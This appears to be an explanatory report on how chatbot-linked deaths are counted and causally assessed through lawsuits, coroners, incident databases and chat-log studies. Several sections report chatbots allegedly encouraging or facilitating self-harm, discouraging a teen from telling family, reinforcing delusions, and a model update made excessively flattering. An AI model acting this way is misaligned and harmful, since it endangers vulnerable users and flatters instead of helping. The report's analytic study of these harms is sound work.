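Only 38 opinions concern harmful conduct, and the number about chatbot injuries must be smaller still, because the category includes other kinds of cases. One is about a railway's use of AI to monitor its tracks. In another, a company complained that a customer had used its AI service without paying. A third concerns the sexual assault of an Uber passenger after a model had flagged the ride as high-risk.

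The researchers then compared the opinions with a March 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, which held about 988 incidents, judging by their percentages. Discrimination and unequal performance made up 14.9 per cent of incidents but at most 6.4 per cent of opinions, whichever total is used. Failures and limitations of AI systems made up 26.4 per cent of incidents and had no clear counterpart among the legal categories. Intellectual property was the largest subject of litigation apart from the use of AI in court, but the closest category in the database held only two incidents.

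Yu and colleagues conclude that federal outcomes depend less on where AI causes harm than on which harms existing law recognises. The comparison supports this only roughly. A single researcher matched the two sets of categories, and some fit badly. The database is itself selective, because its editors rely largely on news reports. A lawsuit can also produce several opinions or none.

Most chatbot death suits, including the Raine case, the Wan case and the other coordinated suits, also fall outside the study because they are in California's state courts. The Garcia, Lyons and Tumbler Ridge suits went to federal courts, but the first seven federal suits over Tumbler Ridge were filed four days after the researchers' last search. The figure of 38 is therefore not a count of people harmed by AI, or even of American lawsuits about such harm.

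### How medical malpractice researchers measured selection

Medicine is one of the few fields in which researchers have measured how many harms lead to legal claims. In a 1991 paper from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, Russell Localio and colleagues matched the records of 31,429 patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984 with the state's malpractice claims. Doctors had reviewed the hospital records to decide which patients had been injured through negligence.

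Reviewers judged that negligence had injured 280 patients, and eight of them filed a claim. That came to about 1.5 per cent once the researchers had weighted the sample to represent all of New York State. The state had roughly one malpractice claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries, or 13 per cent, but most of the claims in the sample came from patients who, in the reviewers' view, had not been injured by negligence. Dividing claims by injuries would therefore have made negligently injured patients seem almost nine times as likely to sue as they were.

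In a 2006 study, David Studdert and colleagues had doctors review 1,452 closed malpractice claims from five American insurers. The reviewers found no injury in 3 per cent of the claims and no medical error in 37 per cent. Patients received money in 73 per cent of the claims involving an injury from an error, and in 28 per cent of those involving an injury but no error. Payment was therefore a useful but unreliable sign of error, and nearly a fifth of the paid claims involved no error.

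These percentages do not apply to chatbots. An even smaller share of chatbot harms might lead to claims, because a family may not know about a conversation in the way a patient knows about an operation. But a chatbot log preserves the exact words, which could help lawyers recognise a strong case. The two studies do show that most real injuries can go unclaimed while many claims involve no error, so the number of people harmed could be higher or lower than the number of lawsuits.

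An equivalent chatbot study would have to begin with deaths, not lawsuits. Researchers could draw a random sample of suicides from coroners' and medical examiners' records and obtain the chatbot logs. Clinicians who did not know which families had sued would judge the chatbots' replies. Getting the logs would be the hardest part. Giacomazzo reports that Reiley has urged OpenAI to let researchers study dead users' conversations, but that Sam Altman has refused to release them without the users' consent. OpenAI could ask users in advance for permission to share their conversations after they die, much as people register as organ donors.

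### Suicides to expect among a billion users

Any count of deaths also needs a denominator, the number of people among whom they occurred. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, according to OpenAI data cited in EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*. A billion is a convenient round number for the users of all chatbots. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. If chatbot users died by suicide at that rate, the expected number of deaths would be:

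1,000,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 90,000 a year

That is about 1,700 suicides a week, whatever the cause. The estimate is rough, because chatbot users differ from the world's population in age, country and health. But it means many people would talk to a chatbot shortly before taking their own lives even if chatbots had no effect on suicide.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15 per cent of the users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Out of 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. Many of them may be counted again in other weeks, so multiplying by 52 would not give a yearly total.

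The 1.2 million are people whose messages suggested that they were in danger. The figure does not show how many were already suicidal before they opened ChatGPT, how many it made worse or how many it helped. It also leaves out anyone who hid their intentions. The 90,000 is the number of suicides expected in a population of that size, so it contains no information about chatbots.

Comparing the lawsuits with either number does not show how common harm is. Concluding that harm is extremely rare because the 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco are few compared with 90,000 deaths would assume that every harmed family sues, and counting the 1.2 million people as ChatGPT's victims would assume that the chatbot caused their distress.

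A rate of harm would have to count the deaths that would not have happened without chatbots. If chatbots raised or lowered the suicide rate among a billion users by 1 per cent, about 900 more or fewer people would die each year. Such a change would be hard to detect because national suicide rates often move by more than that from one year to the next. The lawsuits might look much the same whether chatbots raised or lowered the rate, because families can sue over deaths that a chatbot may have caused, while suicides that a chatbot prevented don't lead to lawsuits.

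Other kinds of harm need their own denominators. Wan's death was not a suicide, so the figure of 90,000 doesn't apply. About 50 million people worldwide have epilepsy, and SUDEP kills roughly one in every 1,000 adults with the condition each year. If epilepsy is as common among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users as it is worldwide, about 5 million of them have it, and about 5,000 would die of SUDEP each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. To estimate how many deaths its advice had added, researchers would need to know how many of those users had changed their medication on its advice, and how many of them would have done so anyway.

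## How incident databases record the same deaths

A death can enter an incident database without a lawsuit or an inquest if someone has published an account of it, usually in a newspaper. Researchers mostly use three databases: the AI Incident Database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor run by the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries), and the repository of AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies). Their methods differ enough that the same death can appear as an allegation in one and as an established fact in another.

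### Human editors at the AI Incident Database

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and a human editor reviews it. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules. In the guide, a "report" is a source document, such as a news article, and an "incident" is the editors' short account of one event, to which they attach all the reports about it.

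Editors admit an incident only if a source describes a specific event, an identifiable AI system and some harm or near harm. They must also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Lawyers call this a but-for test, and the Raines and OpenAI disagree about the answer in Adam's case. The editors do not try to settle such disputes. The database records "publicly documented allegations", so an entry means that a source made a plausible claim about an AI system, whether or not anyone has proved it.

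Before creating an incident record, the editor checks whether the event already has one. A later lawsuit, apology or regulator's notice about the same event becomes another report under the existing record. A separate event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm can be recorded as a "variant".

Under the guide, editors should also write "allegedly" or "reportedly" while a claim is untested, and state a court's formal finding directly. If the parties settle without an admission, the wrongdoing remains alleged. An entry on Sewell Setzer's death should therefore still describe the chatbot's role as an allegation.

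The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI incident classification* describes a tool that helps classify incidents by sending each one twice to Claude Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The model first summarizes the incident and assigns categories of harm and risk, then rates the severity of the harm in the second request.

### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that runs daily and mentions no human check of individual entries. It works as follows:

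1. Event Registry, a commercial news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event".
2. Two OpenAI models sort the events that involve AI. GPT-4o mini discards those that seem irrelevant, and GPT-4o labels the rest as incidents, in which AI led to harm "directly or indirectly", or hazards, in which it plausibly could.
3. The models also label each article, and the most common label decides how the monitor classifies the event.
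4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary from three articles, chosen by the ranking of their outlets.
5. The same model compares the new summary with the ten most similar existing ones and decides whether to merge the events.

The vote in the third step is weaker than it sounds. If twenty newspapers reprint one agency story, that story could get twenty votes.

The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". This is a particular problem for lawsuits, which can produce news for years. The OECD also says it does not independently verify the articles.

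OpenAI's models are therefore classifying deaths that families blame on an OpenAI product. This could be a conflict of interest, but in the entries described below the models tend to overstate ChatGPT's role.

### AIAAIC and the size of the collections

AIAAIC began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became a public-interest resource, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It asks people who use its public form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, for their real names and says it will carefully review submissions against the criteria in a user guide. AIAAIC is especially interested in demonstrable harm and in controversies that a lack of transparency contributed to, so a public dispute about a system can qualify even if nobody was hurt. It is unclear how AIAAIC merges repeated reports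 of one event.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used copies of all three collections, with 7,027 entries from the OECD monitor, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 1,200 from the AI Incident Database. The total of 9,705 counts some events more than once, because the researchers did not remove duplicates across the collections.

These figures are probably out of date. The AI Incident Database's entry on Adam Raine, created in August 2025, is number 1192, and AIAAIC's numbering had passed 1,900 by 2025. Entry numbers only roughly indicate how many incidents a database holds, because editors sometimes merge or retire entries. The copy of the AI Incident Database that Yu and colleagues used in March 2026 held only about 988 incidents, so researchers may also be counting different subsets.

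The number of source documents is clearer. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) gave the AI Incident Database's total in May as 6,173. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gave it as just over 3,000 in September 2024.

The OECD's monitor is the largest of the three collections, but some of its entries are repeats. The OECD gives two growth rates for it on the same page, about 10 and about 30 new entries a day, which would be roughly 3,700 or 11,000 a year.

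### The entry on Luca Cella Walker

The OECD monitor dates its entry on Luca to 31 March 2026, the day of his inquest, almost eleven months after he died. The machine-written summary states that ChatGPT's failure to block harmful information "directly contributed to his death", but the press accounts of the inquest mention no such finding by the coroner.

The OECD entry also includes the model's reason for its classification, which is that the harm "directly followed the use of the AI system, establishing a causal link". This is a mistake, because the order of two events does not show that one caused the other, and Luca might have died that night whatever ChatGPT had replied.

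The monitor's categories may encourage this mistake. A death is not a hazard, because the harm has already happened, and a death that followed a conversation with ChatGPT about suicide is hard to classify as unrelated to AI. That leaves "incident," the only other main category, which requires that AI led to the harm. With a category for disputed incidents, the model could record the death without assigning a cause.

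The OECD labels the text as AI-generated and says it does not represent the organisation's official views. Someone who quotes the sentence as "according to the OECD" would leave out both warnings.

### The entries on Adam Raine

An editor created the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192* (2025) on 26 August 2025, the day Adam's parents sued. The entry dates the incident to 11 April, the day Adam died. Most of the description comes from the family's allegations that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods, validated his attempts and at times discouraged him from telling his family. It also notes that the transcripts reportedly show "empathetic support", which the parents' lawyers gave less prominence.

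The description uses "reportedly" or "allegedly" six times, including for the death and the filing of the lawsuit, even though nobody disputes either. Readers therefore cannot tell from these words which claims are contested. Under the 2026 guide, an editor could state the undisputed facts directly and keep "allegedly" for claims about ChatGPT's role.

The eight reports attached to the entry do not amount to eight confirmations. Two are the same BBC story at different web addresses, one is OpenAI's own statement, and one is a Washington Post article mainly about a girl whose mother found her chat logs. The complaint itself is not among them, although under the current guide the preferred main source for an incident is a primary public document, such as a court filing.

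The number of reports does not measure severity. A 2016 incident in which a security robot rolled over a child in a shopping centre has 27 reports, while an entry on the suicide of a 23-year-old ChatGPT user in Texas has one.

The tags need similar care, because counting them would overstate the number of harmed parties and developers. The entry describes one death but lists nine harmed parties, including "Minors", "ChatGPT users" and "Chatbot users". It also names ChatGPT and GPT-4o among the alleged developers, where the guide would list only OpenAI.

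The OECD's first entry, *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025), is dated one day after the complaint. Its summary attributes the claims to the parents, but the notes on individual articles often do not. One Spanish-language headline quotes the family as blaming ChatGPT for the boy's death, but the model-written note on that article states as fact that using ChatGPT "directly led to harm to a person".

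The AI Incident Database's description and the OECD's summary both omit the lawyers' counts of messages and safety flags. They also omit OpenAI's later claim that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, though the AI Incident Database links to the statement OpenAI published when it answered the complaint.

OpenAI's answer in November apparently led to a separate entry, OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025). It includes two Japanese articles on the company's defence. The model's assessment of one was that it did not establish that ChatGPT had caused the harm, but its assessment of the other was that the events indicated the chatbot's outputs had played a role.

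In April, news about proposed legislation led to another OECD entry, *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026). This time, the summary stated as fact that ChatGPT had given Adam information and encouragement related to self-harm. The model's output described the chatbot's failure as "a direct contributing factor". No court had decided what caused Adam's death between the August and April entries, so the stronger wording did not come from a ruling.

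Popchanovska and colleagues found similar errors when they used another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, to extract companies' and other people's responses to incidents from news articles. They then used Claude Opus 5.5 to compare 375 of the extracted statements with the originals, and it rated 87 per cent as faithful. Most of the others left out a hedge or an attribution, and the errors were concentrated in non-English articles. The OECD's models had a different task, but they also turned many foreign-language articles into short English summaries.

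The Soelberg case shows the same contrast in wording. The title of *Incident 1204* in the AI Incident Database states that ChatGPT "allegedly reinforced delusions" before the deaths. The summary in the OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Paranoia Leading to Connecticut Murder-Suicide* (2025) states, without "allegedly", that the chatbot's responses contributed to Soelberg's deteriorating mental state.

### A lawsuit makes news, and news makes an entry

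Adam's case appears in a court file, a newspaper and two databases, but much of the information came from the complaint, so these are not four independent sources. Bloomberg Government and other outlets published stories about the complaint within hours of the filing, and database entries followed within a day. Adam had died 137 days earlier, but the AI Incident Database had no entry until his parents sued.

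Reporters sometimes add independent evidence. The New York Times article attached to Incident 1192 includes an account of how Adam's friends reacted to his death. But if the lawyers had miscounted the messages in their complaint, newspapers could have repeated the wrong figure without being able to check it.

A new entry may also cover deaths that were already recorded. The OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Mental Health Crises, Suicides, and Emotional Dependence* (2025) was based on coverage of several cases together, and the model's explanation mentions "three confirmed deaths". Adding those three to the entries on individual deaths could count some people twice.

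Trends in entries also partly reflect trends in the news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's material into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. If the share for child safety rises, children may be suffering more harm, or editors may have become more interested after a prominent lawsuit.

### Estimating the cases that neither list contains

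Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then taking a second catch. If half the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many cases are missing from two incomplete lists.

Suppose that 40 deaths have led to lawsuits against chatbot companies, 60 deaths appear in an incident database, and 30 are on both lists. These numbers are invented. The estimated total is:

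40 × 60 ÷ 30 = 80 deaths

Half of the deaths in the database led to a lawsuit, so the method assumes that half of all the deaths did. Together, the two lists contain 70 different deaths out of an estimated 80, so about 10 are missing from both.

The calculation requires the lists to be independent, meaning that a death with a lawsuit is no more likely than any other to be in the database. Chatbot cases break this rule because lawsuits attract reporters. Suppose the true total were 200. The 40 lawsuits would cover a fifth of the deaths, so an independent database of 60 would include about 12 of them, and the calculation would give the right answer:

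40 × 60 ÷ 12 = 200 deaths

If news coverage of the lawsuits raises the overlap from 12 to 30, the estimated number of deaths falls from 200 to 80, although the actual number has not changed. Researchers would then seem to have found nearly every case, when they had found only about a third.

The estimate is also too low because some deaths are more likely than others to reach both lists. Long, shocking chat logs attract both lawyers and reporters, while a death has almost no chance of appearing on either list if nobody learns about the conversations.

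Missed matches can raise the estimate. The AI Incident Database sometimes leaves out a victim's name for privacy, so a researcher might not realise that an entry and a lawsuit concern the same person. If the researcher recognised only 20 of the 30 matches, the estimate would rise to 120. Careful checking can reduce this error, but it cannot make the lists independent. Researchers would need a list that does not depend on publicity, such as a random sample of deaths from coroners' files.

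Even an accurate total would count only deaths that someone could plausibly link to a chatbot. It would not show how many of those deaths a chatbot helped to cause.

### What databases add to legal records

Incident databases can record deaths much sooner than courts do. The OECD's entry on the Soelberg deaths is dated 29 August 2025, 24 days after they happened. The bank representing Suzanne Adams's estate did not sue until December. News coverage came before the lawsuit, so not every entry depends on a complaint.

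Incident databases also cover more countries than court and coroners' records do. The OECD's news feed could pick up a death in a country where nobody sues AI companies and no coroner publishes reports. But a long list of foreign articles can make the coverage look broader than it is. The first Raine entry includes stories from Spain, Mexico, Chile and Peru, all about one death in California.

The AI Incident Database accepts some near misses, which rarely reach a court. For a near miss to count, someone or something outside the AI system must have prevented the harm. One example in the guide is a bank employee who stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who is using a cloned voice. If a chatbot detects that a user is suicidal and refers them to a helpline, the exchange would not usually count, because the chatbot's safeguard worked as designed.

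Health-care researchers have used AIAAIC to find harms that may not reach a court. In *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) combined 12 entries from two trackers of American lawsuits with 19 from AIAAIC. Eleven of the 12 lawsuit entries concerned doctors' clinical decisions, for example when an insurer's software overrode them. Four of the AIAAIC entries concerned the diagnosis of disease, a subject missing from the lawsuits. The sample is small, and two lawsuits appear twice because both trackers listed them.

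Researchers who need a full account of a case usually have to consult sources other than its database entry. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 disputes over AI that they found through the AI Incident Database, academic papers and the news. Their coders disagreed on 12 cases, mainly because the first coder had missed some evidence. They resolved the disagreements by consulting further news reports, regulators' decisions and court documents.

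Many harms never reach a database. According to *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024), people often don't report harm because they know little about what AI systems can do to them. Atherton and McGregor expect their database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events. They advise against using its counts as safety rates without a suitable denominator.

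### Reporting required by law

According to McGregor, companies need records of accidents to improve their products, but voluntary reporting is limited because injured people could use those records to sue them.

Some laws now require companies to report incidents, because testing before release cannot catch every failure, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues. The EU's AI Act counts an incident as serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or later. California's frontier-model law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January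 2026 and requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. It mainly covers catastrophic risks and loss of control over a model, so one user's suicide would not normally qualify. The state's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on the same day, but companies do not have to start filing annual reports until 1 July 2027. Those reports will have to include how many times companies referred users to crisis services, but not how many users died.

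### Comparing the records

The table compares the main public records of a death linked to a chatbot. The delays shown are based on the cases and statistics described earlier and will vary.

| Record | Verification | Coverage | Delay | Public access | Compiler's incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquest | Coroner hears sworn evidence; family and other interested persons can ask questions | Violent, unnatural or unexplained deaths in England and Wales | 31 weeks on average in 2025 | Public hearing, but rarely a public transcript | Coroner must establish how the person died and has no stake in a lawsuit |
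| Coroner's report | Coroner relies on the investigation; nobody audits the report | About one report for every 60 inquest conclusions | At least 56 days from sending to publication, often longer | Free online in most cases | Coroner wants someone to reduce a risk, which need not have caused the death |
| Complaint | Nobody outside the plaintiff's side | Harms for which someone found the evidence, a lawyer and a legal claim | 137 days after Adam Raine's death | Normally public | Plaintiff's lawyers want to win |
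| Released log | Opposing side can challenge errors or omissions | One user's surviving conversations | Almost ten months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting | Whatever the judge does not seal | Each side wants to quote the passages that help it |
| Verdict | Judge or jury decides after cross-examination | The few lawsuits that reach the end of a trial | Garcia's planned trial was 32 months after her son's death | Normally public | Judge and jurors should have no stake, but the parties choose the evidence |
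| Incident database | Human editors check sources at the AI Incident Database; the OECD does not verify its news articles | Mostly harms in the news, in many countries, including some near misses | From the day of the first news story | Free online | Compilers want a broad, useful collection but depend on what the media choose to cover |

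## What these records can show about cause

The people who compile these records use different tests for linking a chatbot to a death. A coroner asks whether the chatbot contributed more than trivially, while a Californian jury asks whether it was a substantial factor. The OECD's monitor includes cases based only on news reports that AI led to harm. These tests all concern particular events, but researchers and regulators often need to know more broadly whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide or violence among their users.

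### General and specific cause

Epidemiologists and lawyers call the claim about users as a whole "general cause" and the claim about one person "specific cause". Good evidence for one can be poor evidence for the other.

A High Court case in London concerned a Mr Bibby, who might have survived with prompt treatment. According to the UK Inquest Law Blog, the judge accepted that survival rates for a group can be part of the evidence, but held that they cannot prove causation "without more". The court also has to look at the individual's circumstances. A consultant had done so in this case, and testified that he would have expected Bibby to live.

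An invented example shows how far statistics alone can go. Suppose heavy chatbot users die by suicide 1.5 times as often as they would without chatbots. Of every 150 deaths among them, 100 would have happened anyway. Someone who knew only that a dead person had been a heavy user would put the chance that the chatbot made the difference at:

(150 − 100) ÷ 150 = 1 in 3

That chance falls short of the balance of probabilities. It would exceed one half only if chatbots more than doubled the risk. The person's conversation log could greatly raise or lower the estimate, which is why a court wants to see it.

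It is just as difficult to draw conclusions about all users from one death. A single well-proved case would establish that a chatbot can contribute to a suicide. Chatbots might still reduce the total number of suicides if, by directing people to help, they prevented more than they caused.

### The tests of contribution

A coroner's court treats conduct as contributing to a death if, on the balance of probabilities, it contributed "more than minimally, negligibly or trivially". UK Human Rights Blog's *Coronial Causation* (2019) quotes the High Court calling this "the crucial test" for deciding whether to let a jury consider a possible cause. There must also be evidence on which the jury could safely make the finding.

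The threshold is low, but the evidence can still fall short of it. *Testing the boundaries of causation in mesothelioma deaths* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021) describes a case in which the High Court agreed that the evidence did not justify concluding that a woman's cancer resulted from asbestos at a particular address. To find that a chatbot contributed to a death, a coroner would similarly need evidence about the particular user and chatbot.

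As an exception, a coroner may sometimes let a jury record a shortcoming that only possibly contributed to a death, as Dolan (2016) explains in *Possible causation and Art 2 conclusions*. If the inquest engages the right to life and someone has admitted the shortcoming, the coroner should direct the jury to record it. The words "may have contributed" on a Record of Inquest are therefore weaker than "contributed", and readers could confuse the two.

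The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025) defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would think contributed to the harm and that was more than "remote or trivial". A bracketed sentence adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. A companion instruction, *CACI No. 431. Causation*, covers harm with several causes, and the rulings it cites confirm that a defendant's negligence need not be the only cause. Even so, Adam Raine's parents would probably have to show that he would not have died as he did without the defendants' conduct.

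Proving cause is easier for asbestos plaintiffs. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims* (2025) allows them to use expert testimony that exposure was a substantial factor in raising the person's risk of cancer. The instruction covers only asbestos cancers, and it depends on decades of research into whether asbestos can cause cancer. Nobody has yet done comparable research on harm from chatbots.

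| Decision | Link required | Certainty required |
|---|---|---|
| Coroner's finding of contribution | More than minimal, negligible or trivial | More likely than not |
| Californian verdict | A substantial factor, normally one without which the harm would not have occurred | More likely than not |
| AI Incident Database entry | The harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI system | A source makes a plausible claim |
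| OECD monitor entry | AI led to the harm "directly or indirectly" | A language model's classification of news articles |

American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own independent act, which breaks the causal chain between an earlier wrong and the death. One exception comes from *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), in which a California appeal court held that a negligent defendant may be liable if the negligence caused a mental condition that led to an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. Courts may also hold a hospital or jail responsible for failing to protect someone in its care. An AI company can argue that the user made a deliberate choice, and the family can reply that suicide was the danger the safeguards were meant to reduce. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs face a similar argument about a killer's decision to shoot other people.

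English coroners face no such rule. The coroner in Leo Barber's case recorded both that Barber had taken his own life and that a forum had contributed to his death.

### What a log can and cannot show

A complete log is excellent evidence of what the chatbot wrote and when, how much someone used it, and whether the company's systems detected danger at the time. A lawyer can use the log to disprove a claim that the chatbot never discussed suicide, or that it always offered a helpline.

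The log is much weaker evidence of the user's life. It may contain nothing about a missed dose of medication, a quarrel at school or a kind word from a friend. Users may write fiction, hide their intentions or consult another chatbot. A log also cannot show what the person would have done if the replies had been different.

Whether a chatbot caused harm also depends on what its use is compared with. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) compares a user's situation with two alternatives, one without the AI companion and one with a more responsibly designed companion. Someone who had nobody else to talk to might be better off with a flawed chatbot than with none, but worse off than with a safer one. A lawsuit over defective design mainly concerns the comparison with a safer chatbot, while a parent deciding whether to let a child use a chatbot also needs the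 comparison with none.

### When use and distress rise together

In several lawsuits, the user's time with the chatbot and the share of messages about self-harm both rose before the death, as the Raines allege of their son. The chatbot may have made an illness worse, or the illness may have led the person to use the chatbot more, which epidemiologists call reverse causation. Both may have happened, each making the other worse. Or something else, such as a breakup or weeks of poor sleep, may have increased both the distress and the time spent with the chatbot at night.

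Timing helps to separate these explanations. If friends noticed withdrawal and sleeplessness before the heavy use began, the illness probably came first. If the person's mood repeatedly worsened after particular replies and improved during breaks from the chatbot, that would point towards the chatbot as a cause. But a chat log records only when someone wrote about a feeling, and suicidal thoughts first mentioned in March may have begun in December. Adam told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was about 11. If so, the chatbot did not start them, though it could still have made them worse.

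In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested the direction of influence between user and chatbot. They used about 390,000 messages from logs donated by 19 people who had experienced delusions. A language model marked each message that endorsed a delusion. The researchers then estimated how much each marked message raised the odds of another, from the same party or the other, and how quickly the effect faded.

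A model in which the user and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which the chatbot did not influence the user. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, with a half-life of about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer, with a half-life of 0.8 turns. The largest accumulated effect was the chatbot's influence on its own later messages.

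This is evidence against the view that chatbots only echo what ill people already believe, but it rests on timing. The method tests whether the chatbot's past messages improve a prediction of the user's next one, and a sleepless week could affect both the user's next message and the chatbot's earlier ones. The model also assumes that the influence of a user's own messages fades at a constant rate. An illness that lasted for weeks might not fit that assumption, and the model could then wrongly attribute some of its persistence to the chatbot. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that hidden causes or a badly specified model could lead them to the wrong conclusion.

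The direction of cause is no clearer over longer periods. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. On a single question about emotional isolation, more use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected.

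### Studies of donated logs and reports

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest study of what chatbots wrote to people who came to harm. The team analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users, many of whom came from a support group for people who feel that chatbots harmed them. One user had died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. The team defined 28 categories of message and used a language model to label the messages.

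Two researchers checked every message that the model had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages marked as suicidal but only 82 of the 133 marked as violent. Automated counts in a lawsuit, such as the 377 flags in the Raine complaint, could contain similar errors unless someone has checked the messages.

After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or mentioned outside help in 56 per cent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 per cent. The paper's figures for violent thoughts are inconsistent. The rate of encouragement is a third in the introduction and a chart, but 17 per cent in the main text. The figure in the main text may be the rate at which chatbots *discouraged* violence, which is 16.7 per cent in the chart.

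*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examined 185 written reports collected by the same support group, the Human Line Project. Users wrote 95 of them, and people who knew users wrote the other 90. Clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the user's beliefs. Four of the 185 reports described a suicide.

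Most of the reported harms began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which could explain the timing, but so could growing use. Publicity may also have affected which harms people reported. Morrin and colleagues call their findings a preliminary signal, not evidence of cause or prevalence.

### What a vivid case proves

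A single authenticated log can prove that a failure is possible. If it shows a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user to die, then the safeguards don't always work, and engineers have a specific failure to fix. Aviation investigators likewise recommend repairs after a single crash.

The log cannot show how often the failure happens. The 10 per cent in the study of donated logs is a share of replies to a few very unwell people, most of whom took part because they felt harmed. Applying it to everyone who mentions suicide to ChatGPT would be a serious mistake. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), a catalogue of disturbing cases, admits that it is "necessarily anecdotal" but demands urgent regulation. The cases support testing and repairing chatbots more strongly than they support keeping people away from them, because whether to keep people away depends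 on how many users chatbots help.

In a Mental Health UK poll cited by Peart and colleagues, 20 per cent of people who had used a chatbot for their mental health said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis. Eleven per cent reported receiving harmful information about suicide, and 9 per cent said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. These groups may overlap, and none of these people can know how they would have felt without the chatbot.

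People who count chatbot harms in patient records can easily overlook the benefits. Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found 181 notes on 126 patients, according to PsyPost, and judged that 38 patients had suffered potentially harmful consequences. Fortune (2026) reported that chatbots had relieved loneliness in "only 32 documented cases" out of the 54,000, but that is nearly as many as the 38 patients potentially harmed. Neither number gives a rate, because staff wrote down only what they noticed or heard about. The study's lead researcher, Søren Østergaard, told Healthcare in Europe that greater staff awareness probably explained part of the rise in such notes, but that he had seen only "the tip of the iceberg".

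The Danish study *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* describes the harm as potential in both its title and its abstract. The OECD's machine-written entry about the study, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), omits this qualification and states that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides".

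### Trials and surveys

Two searches found no cohort study or randomised trial from 2025 or 2026 that measured whether using a chatbot changes the risk of suicide. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review updated in 2026, included 11 studies, but those studies looked at chatbots as tools for assessing or preventing suicide.

The evidence on suicidal thoughts is slight. In *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, an audit of 28 patients at a Nigerian clinic, three patients reported that their suicidal thoughts had worsened after distressing exchanges with a chatbot. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Those who had considered suicide in the past year reported more chatbot behaviour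 that facilitated harm. Reverse causation is an obvious possibility, since people who raise suicide give a chatbot more chances to answer badly.

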